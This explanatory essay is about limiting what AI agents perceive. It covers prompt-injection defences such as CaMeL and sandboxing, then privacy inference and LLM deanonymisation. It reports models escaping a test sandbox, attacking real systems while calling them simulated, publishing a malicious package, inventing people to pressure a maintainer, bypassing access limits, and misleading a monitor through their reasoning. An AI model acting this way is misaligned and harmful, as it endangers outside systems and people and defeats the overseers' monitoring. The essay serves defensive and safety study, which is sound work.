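*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which protects agents that use tools from instructions that may be hidden in their data. CaMeL extends a 2023 idea by the software developer Simon Willison, which divides the agent between two models. A *privileged* model plans the work but never reads untrusted material, and a *quarantined* model reads that material but has no tools. Willison explains both his idea and CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

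Suppose the owner asks the assistant to find the clinic's address in her sister's last e-mail and request an appointment. The privileged model receives her request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail = last_email(sender="sister")
clinic = ask_quarantined("Find the clinic's e-mail address", mail)
send_email(to=clinic, body="I would like an appointment.")
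```

A special interpreter then runs the program. It stores the e-mail in `mail` without showing it to the privileged model. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns an address. The interpreter attaches tags, called *capabilities*, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. Because `clinic` derives from `mail`, it inherits the e-mail's tags.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the tool and its arguments, then return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The owner's policy might allow e-mail to known addresses and require her approval for e-mail to any other address.

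If the sister's e-mail contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for forwarding mail and the program contains no such step. An attacker could still get the quarantined model to return a false address. Willison's original pattern had no defence against this, so CaMeL adds the tags and policies.

CaMeL strictly limits what the privileged model can perceive, since the model can organise work on a mailbox without receiving any of the mail. Willison notes that this could also help privacy. If the privileged model ran on a company's servers and a smaller quarantined model ran on the user's own device, the company would never receive the e-mail.

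### CaMeL in later tests

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL originally stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Two injections succeeded. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that in one, the task was to pay whatever a document specified, and the attacker had changed the document. The other was largely an artefact of scoring, because the benchmark counted a quoted hotel review as a successful attack.

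Later tests support the security claim but show a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

Garby and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%) with each of two models. Switching the policies off roughly doubled the number of completed tasks and let a few attacks through.

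They also found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needs a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would normally never use. Separating the two models is generally enough to stop these attacks, so only the other 47 combinations really test the policies. One exception was a task to follow a file's instructions precisely, for which the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said. With the policies off, two attacks succeeded this way.

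Garby and colleagues' agent lets a plan mark particular untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the agent again made a payment by following a changed document. A rule about where data comes from can't separate a genuine document from a forged one if the user has told the agent to act on that document.

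More capable models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a system where one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests ran CaMeL without policies, so the full drop would probably be larger.

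CaMeL's guarantee fails when agents delegate to one another, even if each agent uses CaMeL. One agent may receive text from a database, correctly treat it as untrusted, and then include it in an instruction to a second agent. The second agent's privileged model treats the whole instruction as a trusted request. In a demonstration, a planted instruction reached the second agent this way and caused it to send job applicants' data to an outsider.

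Peters-Gill and colleagues propose giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and tags stay attached to data as it moves between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that stronger attacks might have.

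Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are a harder case, because the planner has to work without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance that set out what to do in each situation it could foresee. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

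An attacker can't add steps to such a program, but a misleading image can make the quarantined model misreport what is on the screen. The program may then take a branch that suits the attacker. Policies are of little help because the same click might close a notice or delete a file.

CaMeL also relies heavily on its users. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that people who see too many approval requests may start accepting them all. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the design treats the user's initial prompt as trusted. If the owner pastes the sister's e-mail into her request, the privileged model reads the e-mail and any instructions hidden in it.

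### Broad permissions, missed paths and unused sandboxes

Everyday agent software is often far more permissive than these research designs. Rashidi surveys 39 papers on the subject, including a review of 290 public reports of misuse in 13 agent frameworks. The review found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions.

Broad access can cause trouble without an attacker. In another study that Rashidi cites, agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Permissions also tend to outlast the subtask that required them. A research system called PORTICO issues permissions that expire when the subtask ends.

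Lists of forbidden commands are a common but weak way to restrict coding agents. Rashidi reports that researchers tested 1,709 such lists from the code-sharing site GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A computer usually offers many ways to do the same thing, and the list's author has to anticipate all of them. Comet's first file block had the same problem on a small scale. A list of permitted actions is safer because anything its author forgot stays blocked, though users will notice the omissions more often.

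A permission check can also come too late. Two flaws in the coding agent Claude Code, both since patched, let an untrusted project run code or extract data before the user had said whether to trust it.

Many people who use coding agents don't run them in a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, including 68 who used coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Most of those who had never used one had not considered it, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former sandbox users complained most about network settings and having to set up their tools again.

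Prasakis recruited the respondents through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech, and he treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the sample worked in security, so sandbox use could well be lower among ordinary developers. But some major coding agents include their own sandbox, which respondents may not have counted. The survey is reasonable evidence that sandboxes are far from universal, even among technical users, but not a reliable estimate of how many people use them.

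### OpenAI's isolation requirements

Even a sandbox that is on and correctly configured can contain an unknown flaw. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models left their test environment through such a flaw in July 2026. Nobody can write a rule against a specific flaw before discovering it, so OpenAI's new requirements are based on the assumption that any single part of the system may fail.

The requirements in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover more than code that a model has written. Software that merely processes a model's output also needs a stronger sandbox if the output could compromise it. In its later technical report on the incident, OpenAI sets out the rules for high-risk or untrusted work in more detail:

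- Model code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two independent layers of network control restrict it, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster.
- Technical controls should prevent a workload from changing its own network boundary or creating a new route out.
- The workload gets no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that supplies stored web content where a task requires it.
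- Staff have to isolate, restrict or replace any supporting services it can still reach, so that none of them offers an easier way around the sandbox.

One reason to use two layers is that both are less likely to fail than either one alone. If each layer had a 1% chance of failing during a test and the failures were independent, both would fail in one test in 10,000. In practice, failures are rarely fully independent, because one administrator's mistake or one flaw in shared software can affect both layers. A model that makes many attempts also has more chances to find a weakness, and AI systems are finding software flaws faster than before. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries regularly, so that staff can repair weak points before they are exploited.

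OpenAI applies the strictest controls to cyber-related work and to its Astra models, because it thought that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, waiting for staff to move them to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research in that move.

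## Instructions and refusals inside the model

If the owner blocks the folder containing a letter from her clinic, the assistant can't read the letter even to check the clinic's bill for her. An instruction to the model can allow exceptions. She might write, "Leave my medical letters alone unless I ask about my health," and the model then works out which tasks qualify. This limit holds only if the model understands the instruction, puts it ahead of finishing the task, and still does so hours later.

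### How training produces a refusal

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which gives it no particular tendency to respect restrictions. Developers then usually train it on examples, such as a rule followed by a request that would break it and a reply that declines. They also teach it to rank instructions by source, so that the operator's system prompt outranks the user's request and both outrank text on a web page. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

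All of this changes how likely the model is to decline a request, without storing a rule that an inspector could read like a file permission. That likelihood can differ between a short test and a job that takes all day.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to ignore limits if getting round a restriction earns a high score. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its classifiers had flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes in the training of five of its models. In these episodes, the model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and violated the constraint. In 42% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. These rates did not rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that its training consistently rewards this behaviour.

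Badly flawed training has a much larger effect. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to cheat, using 80 environments (training tasks with their simulated surroundings) in which cheating was possible. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI's July incident, this variant attacked the outside company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did.

Anthropic teaches a model to stop by altering an ordinary task so that a legitimate obstacle makes it impossible, then rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these training environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the environments out was a mistake. On a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, where 1 is best,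 a comparison version trained with more of them had a median score of 2, while Mythos 5 had a median of 4.

The choice is understandable, since an assistant that gives up easily is annoying and Anthropic had weak evidence that these environments made the model lazier. But as a result, how well a model keeps to a limit depends partly on a commercial judgment about how persistent it should be, and the owner of a household assistant can't see that judgment.

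### Declining to look and declining to tell

Suppose the owner asks for the boiler warranty and the assistant lists the files in the folder. If the assistant sees a file named "clinic letter" and doesn't open it, it has *declined to look*. The runtime never adds the letter's text to the model's input, so the instruction has limited what the model perceives. If the assistant opens the letter, realises what it is and leaves it out of the reply, it has *declined to tell*. The model has still received the diagnosis, and copies may remain in the transcript and on the model provider's servers.

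An outsider can check whether an assistant opened a letter by reading a complete log of its tool calls. No log can show that the assistant will keep quiet about a letter it has read, so the owner has to rely on how the model behaved in earlier tests.

Declining to look is difficult because the model has to decide before it knows what a file contains. A file called "scan 0412" could be a warranty or a diagnosis. A search tool may also return the first lines of every match, so the model receives part of a letter without choosing to open it. As with live audio, the only option left inside the model is then to decline to tell anyone what it received.

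### Contextual integrity

To judge whether a task justifies opening a medical letter, a model needs some standard of what is appropriate. Much of the research uses *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. The theory describes a flow by who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes.

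Changing one of the five can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. The clinic may send the owner's results to her specialist in confidence, but sending them to her employer changes the recipient and breaks the norm.

The theory also applies to looking, because when the assistant opens the letter, it becomes a recipient, as does any company whose servers run the model. But tests of agents mostly cover what the agent tells other people. They also have to assume widely shared norms, but this owner may not want her sister to learn something that most people would happily tell a sister.

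### Tests of agents with private data

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower principle, *data minimisation*, under which an agent uses sensitive information only if the task requires it. The study ran web agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a shopping site, the discussion site Reddit, and the code-sharing site GitLab. With each task, the agent received an invented chat, e-mail thread or set of notes that mixed useful details with irrelevant private ones. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code after reading a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. It approved the code and mentioned the absence in its public comment.

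Another language model judged whether any of the agent's actions revealed the private details. The tests involved no attacker. The researchers then repeated them with a system prompt that explained which information was sensitive and gave worked examples of reasoning about it.

| Model | Tasks with a leak, before | Tasks with a leak, after | Tasks completed, before | Tasks completed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
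| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The prompt helped every model but modestly reduced the number of tasks completed, mostly through needless refusals, such as declining to comment on a post at all. The improvement was uneven. Among the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, the number in which at least one model leaked fell from 89 to 18 with the new prompt. Among the 20 that involved commenting on GitLab, it rose from 10 to 11.

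AgentDAM puts all the private details in the agent's input from the start, so it measures whether the agent withholds information it can see. AgentDAM also tried using a model to filter the material first, which would have limited what the agent could perceive, but the results were unsatisfactory. AirGapAgent's filter did much better, perhaps because it sorted short labelled entries rather than long conversations.

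Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether sharing each detail would be acceptable, and concluded that such questions make models look more careful than they are. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because they seem to have compared the answers with the agents' task-completion rates instead of their privacy scores. When the answers are compared with the privacy scores from the main results, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o, which answered appropriately 91.5% of the time but avoided leaks in only 63.8% of tasks, and for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on both measures, and the two Llama models did better at avoiding leaks than at answering the questions.

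These models date from 2024, and their successors are far more capable. But in *GapLeak* (November 2026), web agents that lacked something they needed still turned to more sensitive sources they were not authorised to use, and misleading guidance on a website then induced them to disclose what they had gathered. Instructing the agents to use only the access they needed reduced disclosure but did not eliminate it, and they completed fewer tasks.

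*GapLeak* explains this by distinguishing an agent's *authorised scope*, the sources it may use, from its *reachable scope*, the sources it can get to. An instruction narrows only the authorised scope. The owner's request to leave medical letters alone doesn't make them harder to open, so the limit is most likely to fail when the letters contain what the assistant is looking for.

### What Claude did with evidence that the internet was real

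In its September assessment, Anthropic examined a similar problem in its own models, looking at the four incidents in which a misconfiguration gave Claude internet access during hacking tests. In July, Anthropic had suggested that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic now considers that statement too strong because it relied on what the models said they believed.

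The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings simulated. When Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in about 1% of its actions.

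Anthropic then reran the model from chosen points in the transcript after editing the evidence. In reruns that started just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real internet raised how often it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88% of runs. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, a similar share to before. Adding an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

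Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by assuming that a company it recognised as real was part of the exercise. Evidence about whether it had permission therefore affected it far more than evidence about whether the company was real.

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Opus 4.7 only read from the real site | Opus 4.7 tried to change data, bypass a login or scan the site |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
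| A record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The site's notice cut the more aggressive actions by about 90% but reading by only a little more than half. Some of the pages read were public, so reading them may have seemed harmless. Still, anyone relying on a model's sense of harm to limit what it perceives should expect the model to be less cautious about reading than about causing damage.

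Two models sometimes tried to stop. An internal research model broke off its attack when it recognised a real company, though it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When Anthropic gave this model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of finding its target offline. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its impossible task eight times, but its abort command didn't work. A developer who wants a model to stop at a boundary should therefore give it a working way to do so.

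Anthropic also found that a model's reasoning can mislead the software that monitors it. Its offline monitor flagged only around 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. With those claims removed, the monitor flagged about half.

### Boundaries as instructions

These results fit Anthropic's advice to phrase a boundary as an instruction instead of a claim about the environment. A model that believes the false claim "You do not have internet access" has a reason to think every real website is fake. If it stops believing the claim, it has learned only that its testers made a mistake, and it still has no instruction to stay offline.

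In the four incidents, testers told Claude in the prompts that it was offline but didn't state which systems were in scope. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar incident with one of its own models in a test run by the same partner, Irregular. Testers had told that model it was offline too, and it exploited a real website whose domain happened to match the name of the fictional target.

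Even a clear instruction has less effect as the model keeps working. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope shortly before harmful actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its input, 55% when one turn followed the reminder, 45% when two did and 40% when three did. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The results suggest that repeating a boundary throughout a long task would help. They don't show how well an instruction in the opening prompt would have worked, because the reruns began after the model had gone far off course.

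### The UK evaluation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an evaluation with live internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated networks, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Because the network didn't confine the agents to the exercise, AISI had to rely on the prompt to do so.

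OpenAI reports that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training not to deceive people online.

AISI found 19 actions beyond the intended scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

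This happened partly because some prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also went outside the permitted scope in some runs where they had everything they needed, and misunderstanding the scope does not explain all of it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

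The model could often judge the situation correctly when someone asked, but it didn't act on that judgment while pursuing the task. That is a poor result for a layer whose main advantage is judgment. A household assistant with the same flaw might correctly explain why the clinic letter is private, then open it to finish a form.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have grouped together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta accidentally left their tests connected to the internet, and AISI deliberately gave its test internet access. In his view, the common failure was a lack of monitoring. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm after three days, but AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. According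 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI is now adding such monitoring and finer network controls, and open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests.

### Working around restrictions

The summer's incidents all happened in hacking tests, which reward persistence and involve breaking into systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) extends the concern to other evaluations and to work inside the company. It sorts the actions into four categories, including one in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and another in which it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

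The other two categories directly concern perception. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it bypassed limits in its own web-fetching tool. In both, the restriction should have kept information out of the model's input, and Claude treated it as an obstacle instead of a reason to stop. Anthropic judges these actions significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and reports minimal real-world impact. They matter here because an assistant faces much the same choice in ordinary work, for example when it reaches a locked page while looking for a boiler manual.

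A model may also keep pursuing the same aim after an outside system blocks its action. In a limited number of reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic added the classifier that screens an agent's actions in its coding product. Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the classifier also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block.

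### Whether newer models respect limits better

Anthropic replies to much of this that its newer models behave better. To test them, it built simulations of the summer's incidents. In one, the only solution to a hacking task lay outside the permitted scope. In another, the model couldn't finish a coding or data task without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Both sets of runs were new, not replays of the original transcripts. The hacking figures come from 150 runs.

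| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking task | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox results support Anthropic well, but the hacking results do so only in comparison with Mythos 5, which behaved unusually badly. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the older models involved in the real incidents. Anthropic warns against using these figures to rank the models precisely, because an automated auditor adapts each scenario to provoke bad behaviour.

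The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 31% and 33% figures arguably overstate how often they would act this way on real systems. But Mythos 5 also said the real internet was simulated, so a model's statement that its environment is simulated is weak reassurance. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

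Good behaviour in a test is ambiguous too, because a model may behave well when it suspects that someone is evaluating it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Some independent evidence supports the training explanation, since the comparison version of Mythos 5 with more practice at stopping reasoned with less bias. But that comparison also took place in simulations, so it can't rule out awareness of the evaluation.

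Anthropic also placed its models at the point where the internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped. Mythos 5.1 did best, backing off within ten turns in about 14% of reruns, while Opus 5 never did. Both were continuing another model's work, which may have made them less likely to stop than if they had started the task themselves. But agents often take over half-finished work, and they could harm a company even if they would have stopped when starting from scratch. So AISI (2026) now requires its own test environments to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

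## What a system can infer from the information it still receives

Suppose every limit described so far works. The microphone is off while the sisters talk, the kernel blocks the folder with the clinic letter, and the model follows its instructions. The assistant might still work out the diagnosis. The owner's calendar shows a weekly appointment at an address that belongs to a cancer clinic, her pharmacy e-mails her when a prescription is ready, and she has started asking for recipes that are easy on the stomach. She left these channels open because the assistant needs them for ordinary work.

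A perception limit blocks one channel, but other channels can carry the same fact the owner wants to protect. AirGapAgent's minimizer has the same problem. If it removes a diagnosis but leaves the list of medications, anyone who knows what the drugs treat can infer the diagnosis.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory sets an upper limit on what a system can work out. Let *S* be the secret and *O* everything the system observes. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The *mutual information* between *S* and *O* is the average amount by which observing *O* reduces uncertainty about *S*:

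I(*S*; *O*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *O*).

Here H(*S*) is the uncertainty about *S* before observing *O*, and H(*S* | *O*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is zero exactly when *O* is statistically independent of *S*.

The system then processes its observations in some way *f*, which could be a one-line rule or a week of reasoning by the best available model. The *data processing inequality* states that

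I(*S*; *f*(*O*)) ≤ I(*S*; *O*).

Processing cannot add information about the secret that the observations lacked, even if it is partly random, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the secret. If the processing loses nothing relevant, its output contains as much information about the secret as the observations did.

If nothing the assistant receives depends on the diagnosis, it can therefore only guess from how common each illness is, however capable it is. When the input carries some information about the diagnosis, a better reasoner can infer more from it, up to a fixed limit.

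"Everything the system observes" includes what a model learned in training, and it covers all the observations taken together. Suppose the owner adds a random digit to each digit of her PIN, ignoring carries, and keeps the sums in one file and the random digits in another. Neither file alone carries any information about the PIN, but together they determine it exactly. Someone who checks each channel separately could therefore miss a leak.

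### An example with two motion sensors

Suppose someone is equally likely to be at home or away, so the uncertainty is one bit. A motion sensor in the hall gives the right answer 90% of the time in either case. After one reading, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the sensor supplies about 0.53 bits. No analysis of that reading, however clever, can extract more.

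Now add a second sensor that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If both indicate that the person is at home, the probability that she is there is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 98.8%.

The sensors agree 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, their readings cancel out and the probability returns to 50%. Averaged over both cases, the pair supplies about 0.74 bits. A program that reads only the first sensor gets 0.53 bits, while one that combines the two readings correctly gets the full 0.74.

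Someone who has to guess every time is right 90% of the time, whether they have one sensor or two. But with two, they also know which guesses to trust. This is very useful to a burglar, who can wait for an evening when both sensors indicate an empty house.

If the owner disconnects one of the sensors, the available information falls from 0.74 bits to 0.53, a loss of less than a third. The other sensor still provides most of the information, though she may feel that she has cut it off. This calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If the second sensor only repeated the first one's signal, disconnecting it would remove no information. Real channels in a home probably fall between these two cases.

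### Sensors with unintended inputs

A switch that disconnects a device's microphone leaves its other sensors working. *Gyrophone* (Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly, 2014) showed that a phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, also responds slightly to sound. At the time, apps on iPhones and Android phones needed no special permission to read the gyroscope.

People could not understand the resulting signal, but programs trained on it did much better than chance. They picked out the right speaker from a group of ten about half the time. They recognised 65% of spoken digits when trained on that speaker's voice, and at most 26% otherwise. Combining signals from several phones raised the 65% to 77%, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the two motion sensors.

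Michalevsky and colleagues did not demonstrate recognition of fluent speech, and their experiment used phones from more than a decade ago. Still, a user who had denied an app access to the microphone would reasonably have assumed that it received no speech at all. The researchers recommended limiting how often software can read the gyroscope. This reduces the information about speech available to any recognition program, including one better than theirs.

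The gyroscope was a sensor that someone could list, but *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that picked up radio signals although nobody had given them a receiver. An evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate designs and recombines the ones that score best, was connecting ten transistors on a real circuit board. The aim was a circuit that oscillated steadily at 25 kilohertz without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing.

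Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial. They scored well because these signals were steady enough during the very short measurement.

Some other circuits stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person brought a hand close and stayed high while the person remained there. Much like the motion sensor in the hall, those circuits carried information about whether somebody was present, although no one had designed them to do so.

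The experiment supports Lampson's doubt that anyone can list every channel in a system, but it does not show that a language model on an ordinary server could turn itself into a radio. The circuits had no aims, and the algorithm selected them purely by score. Bird and Layzell had also dropped the design rules that keep ordinary electronics insensitive to such effects, and they let the algorithm rewire the hardware.

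Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance which signals can reach the simulated device. A developer who tests a perception limit only in simulation will therefore find only the channels that somebody thought to include.

### Personal details in ordinary text

Language models infer unstated information mainly from text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models of that period comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight traits of each user, including age, income and place of birth. The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city.

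An answer counted as correct if it matched the label that the researchers had assigned by reading the profile, so the accuracy partly measures agreement with careful human readers. The models were far cheaper and faster than those readers, and still inferred many traits after a commercial tool had removed the explicit personal details, because slang and context remained.

Later work shows that what a system can infer from the same information depends heavily on how it reasons. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match accounts on the discussion site Hacker News to the same people's LinkedIn profiles after removing direct identifiers. They set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its matches to be correct. Searching for similar profiles found 4.4% of the true matches. When a model also reasoned about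 the most promising candidates, the figure rose to 45.1%, even though the people had written nothing more.

These users had linked their two accounts publicly, so they were probably easier to match than people who try to stay anonymous. But the jump from 4.4% to 45.1% shows that a failed attempt is weak evidence of how much a channel leaks. A test with today's best model gives a lower bound on the information in the channel, and a better model may raise that bound next year using the same stored text. An upper bound requires knowing how the channel works, for instance that its wire is cut.

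*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell who wrote a single text without web access, tools or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the model had to rely on what it knew of the reviewers' other writing.

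The researchers also asked models, at different levels of reasoning effort, to identify Reddit users from their comments. They grouped the accounts by the model's self-reported familiarity with each username.

| Familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2, lowest effort | Fable 5.2, highest effort | Opus 5.5, lowest effort | Opus 5.5, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
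| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% | 11.2% | 33.6% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% | 61.0% | 76.0% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 87.8% |

More reasoning helped most when the model had some memory of the person but could not easily retrieve it. It did little for accounts the model didn't know, because neither the comment nor the model's training connected the writing to a username. Fable 5.2's 7.7% suggests that a model's rating of its own familiarity doesn't exactly predict the ceiling. The "a little familiar" group was small, with 19 accounts for Fable 5.2.

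Additional information can improve a model's accuracy as much as additional effort. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy at identifying who wrote each of 2,000 sampled reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible accuracy was 84%, because the model had to choose from the list and some reviewers had opted out of it. The list did not show who wrote which review, but combined with the text, it ruled out most of the wrong answers.

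Fable 5.2 also tended to report higher confidence when it was right. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it had the correct author 87% of the time. Anyone using it to unmask people could therefore ignore its low-confidence answers.

The inequality can also help a person who wants privacy. Rewriting a text before the model receives it is a form of processing, so it can only reduce the information about her, provided it adds no new clues. Desai and colleagues had another model paraphrase texts to disguise their authors' style. Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying authors fell from about 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on private peer reviews. In many cases, the content still pointed to the author. Deleting old posts doesn't help against a model that has already been trained on them.

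### Places in photographs

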